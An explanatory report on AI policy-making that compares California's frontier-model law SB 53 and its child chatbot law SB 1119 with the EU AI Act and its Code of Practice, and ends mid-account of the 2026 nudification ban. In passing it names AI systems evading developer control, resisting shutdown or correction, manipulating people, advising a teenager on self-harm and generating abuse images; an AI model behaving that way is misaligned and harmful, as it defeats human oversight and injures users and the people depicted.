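# Industry and civil society coalitions and which AI risks reach the regulatory agenda

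## How AI risks reach lawmakers, and what coalitions do

Some AI laws protect particular people, above all children and victims of sexual abuse, from products already on the market. Others address what the most capable general models might make possible, such as a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or a system that escapes its developer's control. AI companies, child-protection groups, AI safety groups and trade associations lobby on both kinds of law, sometimes together and sometimes against one another. Legislators cannot take up every issue at once, and it is unclear whether work on harms to identifiable victims draws attention away from the most capable models, draws more attention to them, or makes no difference.

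California passed a law of each kind in a single two-year session. On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on catastrophic risks from "frontier" models, the largest and most powerful ones. Its supporters argued mainly from an expert report. On 10 September 2026 he signed Senate Bill 1119, which restricts how chatbots may interact with children. Supporters call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that he died after "receiving tips from ChatGPT". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

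### Two kinds of risk, one technology

Frontier-model risks are severe, large-scale harms from the most capable general AI models. SB 53 turns the idea into a legal test. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

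- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

For this purpose, a frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act has a similar category for the most capable general models, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and places extra duties on their developers.

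The Californian definition counts only harm from a single incident, so it excludes harm that builds up over many separate conversations, however many people are affected. SB 53 does not cover a death like Adam Raine's, because it is one death and because advice on self-harm is not among the three kinds of conduct in the definition.

Identifiable-victim framing presents a risk through particular people already harmed, or through a clearly recognisable group such as children. Advocates can choose whether to use it for different kinds of harm. They could describe an AI-run cyberattack through one patient in a hospital that lost power, or describe chatbots and self-harm entirely in percentages. In practice, the framing tends to be used for some risks more than others, because advocates for children have real families to speak for and people worried about engineered pandemics mostly do not.

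The technology overlaps too. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* analysis (2026) notes that developers typically build these chatbots on large language models. SB 53 covers the most advanced models in the same family. Nudification tools, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-made images of child abuse also often come from adapted general image models. A rule on how developers test and release general models can therefore reach both sorts of harm, while a rule on chatbots for children applies only to those chatbots.

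In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas object to sorting AI harms into "near term" and "long term". They point out that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures of control may do serious damage within a decade.

### How a problem becomes a bill

The legislative agenda is the set of problems that lawmakers are working on. Many subjects get speeches and newspaper columns but never reach it. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of the difference in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport in and around the US federal government.

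Kingdon described three streams that run more or less separately. In the problem stream, people start to see a condition they had put up with as something the government should fix, often after a disaster or a shocking case. In the policy stream, specialists draft and redraft proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. The political stream includes elections, the public mood and organised pressure. A subject comes up for decision when somebody joins all three streams while a "window" is open, and windows tend to close quickly.

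Adam's Law fits this pattern closely. The death of a named person drew attention to the problem, earlier chatbot bills provided draft language, and few politicians want to vote against protecting children. SB 53, by contrast, came out of a governor's expert working group, so the policy stream was well developed, but the bill addressed a problem that experts expected and no voter had experienced. Scientists' warnings about global warming similarly drew little public notice until the American heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

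Kingdon left open how much one subject's success reduces attention to others. *The rise and fall of social problems*, by the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), centres on this question and treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "arenas" such as the news media and legislatures. Each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", because a newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many hearing days. A problem needs sustained drama to stay in view. Geels and Penna summarise the result in a 2015 passage quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*. A few problems reach celebrity, more keep some public notice because professionals and activists work at it, and most stay on the margins.

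Hilgartner and Bosk are often cited only for the idea of competition, but they also held that links between arenas create feedback that makes a problem grow. For example, a lawsuit makes news, the news prompts a hearing, and the hearing makes more news. They expected successive waves of problem definitions too. Whether chatbots and catastrophic risk compete therefore depends on whether legislators see them as two problems or as one problem, AI, that advocates define in different ways. If legislators see one problem, a hearing on chatbots could make more room on the agenda for frontier models.

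In *Social Construction of Target Populations* (1993), Schneider and Ingram argued that officials treat a group according to its political power and public image, which together define four types. Advantaged groups, such as business and veterans, have power and a good image. Contenders, such as the rich and big unions, have power and a bad image. Dependents, such as children and mothers, have a good image and little power. Deviants, such as criminals, have neither power nor a good image. Politicians want to be re-elected and want policies that look effective, so they direct benefits to the advantaged and punishment to deviants.

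The prediction for dependents is mixed. Officials "want to appear to be aligned with their interests", but dependents cannot reward them at the polls, so they often get symbolic gestures, information campaigns and rules made on their behalf instead of money. The same logic applies to groups that bear the burden of regulation. Governments prefer to let advantaged groups regulate themselves, while for contenders they favour rules that look harsh but have little effect.

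These predictions fit SB 53 fairly well and Adam's Law badly. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which is close to the self-regulation that Schneider and Ingram expected for business. The predictions implied that Adam's Law would be symbolic, but in the California Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*, the bill's three authors listed independent audits, liability for harmful outputs and a right for families to sue. Perhaps children benefit from the political power of their parents, who vote. Perhaps big technology companies have moved from the "advantaged" group to the "contender" group, and legislators now gain by burdening them.

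The theory also applies to a group missing from the table, the potential victims of an engineered pandemic. Schneider and Ingram remark that motorists have no particular public image, although drunk drivers do. Potential pandemic victims are like motorists in that they include everyone, so nobody in particular speaks for them. Images can change, though, and much of the manoeuvring over a bill is about who the victims are. Schneider and Ingram write that some people saw those with AIDS as little better than criminals until the disease had victims such as children, haemophiliacs and the basketball player Magic Johnson.

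Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, in *Social Construction and Policy Design*, counted 111 empirical applications of the theory between 1993 and 2013, so many researchers have found it useful. But Kreitzer and Smith (2018), in *Reproducible and Replicable*, pointed out that in almost 25 years nobody had systematically sorted politically salient groups into the theory's four categories or measured how much people agree on where each group belongs. The later article *Social Constructions of Children and Youth* applies all four categories to young people. Teenagers are especially hard to place, and Schneider and Ingram cite teenage drivers as a subset with a bad image.

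The usual shorthand for why an industry might ask for regulation comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983). Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, took the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws shut down the competition. Regulators are also content because a simple closing rule is easy to administer. Yandle thought such efforts succeed most where the "solution" to a broad public concern also moves money from one group to another, in this case from bartenders to bootleggers.

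A company that supports a bill is a bootlegger only if it stands to gain materially, for instance from a rule that costs rivals more or a mild law that heads off a harsh one. Bootleggers also gather around issues other than child protection. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported SB 53, and Bristow and colleagues record a dispute over whether AI companies profit from talk of existential risk. In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Dudley (2018) drew on her years in government and found the pattern everywhere, but she added that the moral arguments that win vary a good deal from one administration to the next. Even a strong alliance can lose, and Yandle observed that the saloon was still there and usually open on Sundays too.

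### Four ways to act together

A coalition is a group of organisations that act together on a policy. Some ways of acting together bind the partners more than others, and different ways leave different evidence.

Joint sponsorship of a bill is the most visible thing coalitions do. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea or helped with the drafting, and then rounds up support. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists three sponsors for the frontier law: Economic Security California Action, the Secure AI Project, and Encode, an AI advocacy group founded by young people. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1119* analysis (2026) lists the source of the chatbot law as "Author", which means no outside group sponsored it.

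A company-funded campaign body campaigns under its own name with a company's money, and the funder may appear only in financial filings. Ballot measures encourage this arrangement because collecting signatures and buying advertisements is expensive. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They later halted it after other child-safety and civil society groups criticised both its content and the decision to bypass the legislature. To assess any such body, a reader needs to know who paid and who had the final say on the text.

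In a technical partnership, a charity and a company share tools or expertise without lobbying. For example, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain supplies companies with digital fingerprints of known abuse images so that they can block them. This work can be useful, but it also gives the company a respected partner to point to and the charity a reason to stay on good terms. Of the four forms, it is the hardest to connect to a vote, because any effect would come from what people choose not to say.

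Organisations that support the same bill without any contact look like a coalition from outside, but strictly speaking they are not one. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists can support the same regulation without ever meeting. SB 53 had supporters as varied as Common Sense Media, a council of ironworkers' unions, AI for Animals and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. A list of supporters in a committee document proves that each organisation took a position, but not that any of them were in contact with each other.

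### Crowding out, support building and independence

Crowding out happens when attention, time or political support given to one risk reduces what another receives. In debates about AI, the accusation has mostly been that extreme risks crowd out present harms, the reverse of the concern about Adam's Law. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Researchers who study present harms replied that the letter gave disproportionate attention to speculative ones, and some said that talk of extinction had "hijacked" the conversation. Bristow and colleagues report that people focused on extreme risks dispute this imbalance, and that the two sides disagree about how far resources are zero-sum. If resources are zero-sum, child safety could crowd out risks from frontier models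 just as easily.

To support crowding out, a legislative history would have to show one issue losing something scarce to another. For example, a committee chair might cancel a hearing on a frontier bill and give the slot to a chatbot bill, or a negotiator might give up a clause on frontier models to get one on children. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of independent audits due to start in 2030 and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But the opposition came from business groups, and nothing on the list went to children's advocates in exchange, so the cuts are good evidence of bargaining but no evidence of crowding out.

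A clearer trade could arise over pre-emption, where a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress overrode state AI laws but exempted those on child safety, children's groups might drop their objections, and state laws on frontier AI would then lose some of their allies. Comparing successive drafts of the bill with dated letters from those groups could show whether their opposition ended when the exemption appeared.

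Support building happens when action on one risk makes action on another more likely, through shared allies, lawmakers, arguments or legal tools. Kingdon described a similar effect, which he called spillover, where success on one subject opens a window for a neighbouring one. One sign of it would be the same sponsors moving from bill to bill, which is common in California. Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and supported Adam's Law. It had also backed an earlier chatbot bill, AB 1064. Common Sense Media, which supported SB 53, sponsored AB 1064, according to its *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 53 and was an author of Adam's Law. Senator Steve Padilla, another author of Adam's Law, voted for SB 53 in 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for Adam's Law in two committees.

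Much of this evidence is weak. The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 and Adam's Law by 39 to 0, so we learn almost nothing from a senator's vote for both. The Senate was more divided later, when it accepted the Assembly's version of SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* record (2025). Overlap among advocacy groups is better evidence, since they choose where to use their few staff, but even their alliances did not simply carry over from one bill to another. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego's law school, supported SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* analysis lists it among the opponents of the chatbot bill in April 2026, and by July it was offering to support the bill if amendments made it stronger.

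The press release for Adam's Law, a child-safety bill, credits three earlier measures: SB 243, on chatbots and self-harm; AB 1064; and AB 1043, on signals of a user's age. It does not credit SB 53 or any other frontier AI legislation, although Adam's Law and SB 53 both rely on risk assessment and incident reporting. Adam's Law also includes independent audits, which had been dropped from SB 53.

Two risks are independent when each follows its own course and neither affects the other, and separate timetables are the sign of this. SB 53 goes back to Newsom's 2024 veto of an earlier frontier bill, the working group he then set up, and that group's June 2025 report. Adam's Law grew out of SB 243, Newsom's veto of AB 1064 with a promise of a new bill the following year, and the abandoned ballot measure. Each step in either history can be explained without the other. The separation was not complete,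 because both bills passed through the same Assembly committee, under the same chair, and went before the same governor. Independence is also the hardest of the three to establish, because the files don't show whether a connection is missing or was never recorded.

### Why the order of events proves little

Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025 and SB 243, a child-safety law, on 13 October (Nguyễn, 2025, *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*). Adam's Law, also on child safety, followed within a year. The frontier law may have cleared the way for the child-safety laws, or legislators may have dealt with frontier models in a weak form and then turned to children without returning to the subject. The dates fit both readings equally well. The two-week gap can be explained by the legislative calendar, since Californian governors sign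 or veto most bills in the weeks after the legislature finishes its work.

The evidence can mislead in three ways. First, general alarm about AI may drive both chatbot laws and catastrophic-risk laws, so the two would rise together without either helping the other. Second, a company that expects a strict frontier bill next year may back a children's bill this year to earn goodwill, so its response would come before the bill that prompted it. Third, some of the most important cases are bills that nobody drafted, which leave no record. Schneider and Ingram noted that officials facing an awkward issue may make "strenuous efforts to keep such issues off the agenda", so the clearest case of crowding out would also have the least evidence.

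A convincing case therefore needs evidence of a mechanism as well as a sequence, preferably from documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome, such as successive drafts, dated letters or hearing schedules. Lawmakers' later statements help less, because politicians have reasons to give flattering accounts. It also helps to compare two legislatures that faced similar frontier bills when only one was also considering a children's bill. A cancelled hearing supports crowding out only if the chair lacked time for both bills and the record rules out ordinary reasons, such as too few votes or a request for delay from the bill's author.

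## The EU AI Act, 2021–2025: from protected groups to general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act went through several drafts, and comparing them can show which issues gained ground and which lost it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its version in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators from all three settled the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. A separate Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply, went through three drafts before its final version in July 2025.

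Between 2021 and 2025, debate over the AI Act shifted from AI that affects job applicants, migrants and children to the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Some critics concluded that concern about the most capable models had crowded out concern for people AI already harms.

### A law built on uses and affected people

The Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use. It would ban a few practices and put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses in areas such as education, recruitment, policing and migration. Chatbots and deepfakes would face transparency rules, and most other AI would face no new rules. An estimated 10 to 15 per cent of all AI would count as high-risk, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy.

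One of the bans covered AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age or to physical or mental disability and distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Schaake (2021), in *The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave the young, the elderly and people with disabilities as examples of protected groups. The Commission's own example was a talking toy that encourages children to behave dangerously. The clause was not based on a named victim, but it used identifiable-victim framing in the broader sense, because anyone can recognise the groups.

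Rights groups thought the clause too narrow. On 30 November 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a joint statement drafted with nine other organisations, including the European Disability Forum. They asked legislators to ban the exploitation of any sensitive or protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, migration status or economic status, and to drop the need to prove harm. They also wanted organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it publicly, and they wanted affected people to have a way to complain. None of the statement's nine goals dealt with general-purpose models.

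About 120 organisations signed EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), from Amnesty International to associations of migrants, sex workers and app drivers. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on extreme risks, also signed, although the statement was about discrimination, surveillance and redress. Signing takes little effort, and a note under the list of signatories describes the text as a baseline that some of them went beyond. Still, groups focused on extreme risks and groups focused on fundamental rights started out on the same side of this law.

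Children's organisations were less prominent. The World Organization for Early Childhood Education signed, but from May 2022 the main EU proposal for child-protection groups was a separate law on detecting child sexual abuse online. Many digital rights groups opposed that proposal as mass surveillance of private messages, which probably made an alliance on the AI Act harder.

### General-purpose AI enters the text

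A general-purpose AI system, such as a large language model, is one that people can adapt to many tasks. The Commission had left such systems out of its proposal. Council minutes that Schyns obtained record the Commission's view that a definition was unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". A Council draft added them in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT and in the same month as the rights groups' statement. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, then proposed that developers of these systems carry out their own conformity assessments. At this stage governments were mostly arguing about who should be responsible when one company builds a model and another puts it to a risky use, and catastrophic risk played little visible part in the debate.

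The large American companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever applied a model to a high-risk purpose. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, and that the rules on data, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose systems, arguing that developers who do not know a tool's purpose cannot meet requirements that depend on it. The US government made a similar case in an unofficial paper that September.

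This argument has some merit, since no developer can foresee every product that customers will build. But customers cannot inspect the training data and are much less able to test the model, so a rule that binds only them leaves some risks that nobody is in a position to address. Small European firms had reason to worry about this. The European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign an industry letter against the general-purpose rules, and that it had advised those firms not to sign.

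The Council's December 2022 position postponed the question by leaving the Commission to work out the detailed requirements at least a year and a half later. Schyns described the likely delay as a win for Big Tech. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before the Council adopted its position, and the subject became much harder for Parliament to ignore.

MEPs had already divided along party lines. In amendments from 2022, the Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developers to meet only rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the conservative ECR group wanted to exclude general-purpose systems. In March 2023 the two lead MEPs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to class systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament dropped this idea by June,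 but it created a category of "foundation models". A new Article 28b would require their developers to account for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributes the retreat from a general high-risk label to lobbying, and its counts of registered meetings do show very unequal access:

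| Who reported the meetings | Period | Meetings on AI | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs | January to mid-October 2023 | 277 | 185 | about 1 in 10 |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023, up to the autumn | 97 | 84 | 12 |

Meetings in Parliament peaked at 67 in March 2023, the month the two MEPs made their proposal. Google had ten meetings with senior Commission officials, nearly as many as all civil society organisations together. The counts are weaker as evidence of influence. They are incomplete because most MEPs did not have to report their meetings. The right-of-centre groups had also opposed a blanket high-risk label in their 2022 amendments, so the March meetings cannot have given them the idea.

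Rights groups by now wanted rules on the models themselves. Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that Parliament's text covered foundation models only to a limited extent. The Observatory wanted them regulated because of social bias, energy use, copyright and the market power of a few companies. The Future of Life Institute, which had argued since 2021 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems, was more concerned with what increasingly capable models might do. People who disagreed about which risks mattered most could therefore support the same article, as one would expect from support building.

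### Three governments object

By October 2023 negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable foundation models", whose developers would face regular vetting by outside experts. The Future Society, a policy institute, estimated that about ten providers would fall into it. Microsoft adapted quickly and, in a paper dated 13 October, days before the press reported the proposed tier, asked governments to regulate only the most capable category of models. It had also asked them to remove references to independent experts. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier, and compared it to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of running crash tests.

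Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) slightly overstates its case in claiming that the companies asked for regulation in public but "fiercely resisted" any regulation of foundation models in private. In its private papers, Microsoft accepted some rules for the most capable models. But a rule limited to those models would have exempted most of the industry, including most of Microsoft's own products, so a company that wanted few duties could also benefit from concern about the frontier.

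European governments did more to halt the talks. France hoped Mistral AI would build a rival to ChatGPT. The start-up launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that the proposed rules effectively prohibited European large language models. He also helped initiate an open letter from 150 European companies, which predicted disproportionate compliance costs and a productivity gap with the United States. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million. Its economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

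In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that foundation-model developers regulate themselves through mandatory codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the risks came from uses of AI and not from the technology. Microsoft had told the Commission in March that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance before the paper came out.

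Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes the governments' turnaround to intense lobbying by the American companies. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, also treats the showdown as part of the industry's lobbying. The governments' arguments do match the companies', but France and Germany had their own start-ups to protect and would probably have objected even without the companies' lobbying. Child protection hardly figured in this dispute. Rights groups and people worried about extreme risks had the same opponents.

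Rights groups lost ground that autumn on the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal would have automatically classed any system in a listed area, such as recruitment or migration, as high-risk. In late October negotiators agreed in principle on a filter that lets companies judge for themselves whether their system poses a significant risk. More than a hundred organisations had called this a dangerous loophole, and Parliament's own lawyers had criticised it. Foundation models were taking up much of the negotiators' time, but they may not have crowded out the rights groups' concerns. Parliament had already put a version of the opt-out into its June position, and companies such as Uber and Snap had complained about the high-risk list on their own behalf. The Observatory, which published the lobbying papers it obtained, describes no exchange of one issue for the other.

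### The deal of December 2023

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act on 9 December 2023. They rejected pure self-regulation and set two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of all these models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act itself does not generally require developers to hire independent auditors.

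The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic), a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate models below it.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Parliament's Article 28b would have required developers of all foundation models to assess foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. The final law requires this only for the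 most capable models, and only for risks that arise from their advanced capabilities.

The same negotiations expanded protection for vulnerable groups. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities now also covers people in "a specific social or economic situation", partly meeting the rights groups' 2021 request. Legislators kept the harm test that the groups wanted removed, and the harm now has to be significant. Public bodies and some private users of high-risk AI must assess its effect on fundamental rights, and affected people can lodge complaints. A 2026 amendment moved the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

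*Byte by byte* says that talk of existential risk gave companies political access and distracted from harms that AI was already causing. The outcome of the Act is hard to reconcile with this. The companies spent 2023 trying to shrink the rules on advanced models, while legislators expanded the bans and the rules on models at the same time. The main loss for rights groups, the high-risk filter, had other causes.

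### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Act only outlined the duties on general-purpose models and left the detail to a code of practice. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for developers to show compliance. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 participants could comment. Three of the four working groups dealt only with models that carry systemic risk. Their chairs were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who had summarised the Commission's proposal in 2021. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) also focuses on systemic risk, with 2 commitments for all developers and 16 for developers of models that carry it.

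The final version appeared on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists four "specified" systemic risks that every signatory to the chapter has to assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model helps to cause attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to build.
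- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort people's beliefs or behaviour strategically, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

For each of the four risks, a signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

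All other risks go through a longer process. The signatory first lists risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It then examines the nature and sources of each one and keeps those that count as systemic. An appendix gives examples for this list, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Under the same appendix, a systemic risk must, among other things, be specific to high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models can make abuse images or reject job applicants unfairly, so a signatory could list either risk and later properly drop it as not systemic.

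### How the list changed

The first draft, from November 2024, was broader. The law firm DLA Piper listed six kinds of systemic risk in it, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. A&O Shearman, another law firm, reported that signatories had to base their risk assessment on this list. By the third draft, in March 2025, the required list had apparently shrunk to the final four. METR, which evaluates advanced models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on that draft, and its summary lists only those four as known unacceptable risks.

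| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | On the list | Always assessed |
| Cyber offence | On the list | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | On the list | Always assessed |
| Manipulation | On the list | Always assessed |
| Automated AI research | On the list | Folded into loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list | An example to consider |
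| Child sexual abuse material | Not in either law firm's list | An example to consider |

MEPs objected quickly, writing in late March 2025 to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. According to ANSA (2025), they accused the drafters of narrowing a text that legislators had agreed, and called this "dangerous, undemocratic". Fortune (2025) reported that the lawmakers, some of whom had helped to shape the Act, blamed lobbying by US technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. Their legal argument was strong, because the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to fundamental rights, and recital 110, which explains the definition, mentions harmful bias and discrimination as well as the spread of illegal content.

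The same complaint applies to child protection. Abuse material is illegal, and image models can produce it in large quantities, yet signatories do not have to test for it as they must test for help with nerve agents. But the objections that received the most press coverage came from legislators and transparency campaigners, and child-protection groups were less visible in them.

Campaigners also objected to how the Code was drafted. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl found that technology companies had "structural advantages", including better access to the drafters (Euronews, 2025). The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to object to the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta described the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Chatham House's *The EU’s new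 AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), however, records that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive, while complaining that it moved too fast and demanded too much technical knowledge. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had meanwhile shifted the emphasis of the company's case, saying in an interview cited by Tech Policy Press that Europe's key problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation.

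The drafters answered mainly on legal grounds. In a closing statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had made difficult trade-offs under "challenging legal constraints". They held that the core requirement of the Act's definition is that a risk be specific to frontier capabilities. They had therefore assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they urged the Commission to enforce them only for such risks. They also worried that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. They did not directly discuss discrimination or abuse material in the statement.

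The drafters had already adopted this reading by December 2024, when the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* assumed that few models would qualify and said that otherwise the drafters might concentrate on the models posing the largest or most severe risks. Their argument is reasonable for discrimination, which does not depend on a model being unusually capable. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole list, because manipulation stayed on it even though much weaker models can also manipulate people.

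### Did frontier risks displace the others?

The claim is partly right about discrimination. The first draft of the Code would have required signatories to assess it, but the final version does not require them to treat it as a systemic risk. The chapter still lists discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk, and its definition of harmful manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. Developers can still consider bias when assessing other risks, but they no longer have to report on it separately.

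It is much less clear that frontier risks took its place. The Code did not limit the number of entries on the list, so the drafters could have included a fifth. Automated AI research, also a frontier concern, lost its separate entry too and was absorbed into loss of control. Every extra entry does mean more testing and paperwork for developers, and Meta and the US government were complaining about the burden while the list was shrinking. One plausible account is that industry pressure led the drafters to shorten the list, and they removed the item that least fitted the frontier-based legal definition. Minutes or comments from the months between the first and third drafts could confirm this account, but the published drafts alone cannot.

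Child sexual abuse material does not fit the claim at all. It was on neither law firm's list of risks in the first draft, but the final chapter names it. The wording is also slightly stronger than it looks. Signatories "will draw upon" the examples, which cover illegal content "including" abuse material, and the chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. A signatory that never considered abuse material would struggle to defend its list of risks, although it could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

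Besides the Code, the Act's high-risk rules cover discrimination in areas such as recruitment and credit, and national criminal law covers abuse images whatever software made them. These laws mostly do not require developers of general models to look for these problems before release. The safety chapter could not have required this for most nudification tools either, because many run on small image models far below the threshold. The EU banned the tools themselves in 2026.

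## The EU's 2026 amendment: a ban on nudification tools and later deadlines

The EU banned nudification tools through a bill meant to lighten the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 as part of a campaign to cut paperwork and make European companies more competitive. The proposal would have postponed the rules for high-risk AI but did not include a ban on nudification tools. The law that came into force eight months later postponed those rules and also banned the tools.

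MEPs voted on the ban and the delay as one text, so the popular ban may have helped the contested delay pass Parliament. The delay may also have had enough votes without the ban.

### The delay came first

The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted to delay them because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were late, and some governments had not set up the authorities that would check it. Under its proposal, the rules would start only once the Commission had decided that standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for one class of system and 2 August 2028 for another.

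Business groups preferred a delay they could plan around. FESI, which represents sporting goods makers, had shared its position with the lead MEPs. In *Projects & Resources*, the European Outdoor Group welcomed a draft report from Parliament's two lead committees that replaced the conditional start with those two fixed dates. The dates remained in the text through every later stage.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that most stakeholders welcomed the Commission's wider digital package, but warned that simplification could upset the balance negotiators had struck in the original AI Act.

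### The Grok images

In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. Within days people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls. Regulators said some of the images showed minors and amounted to child sexual abuse material.

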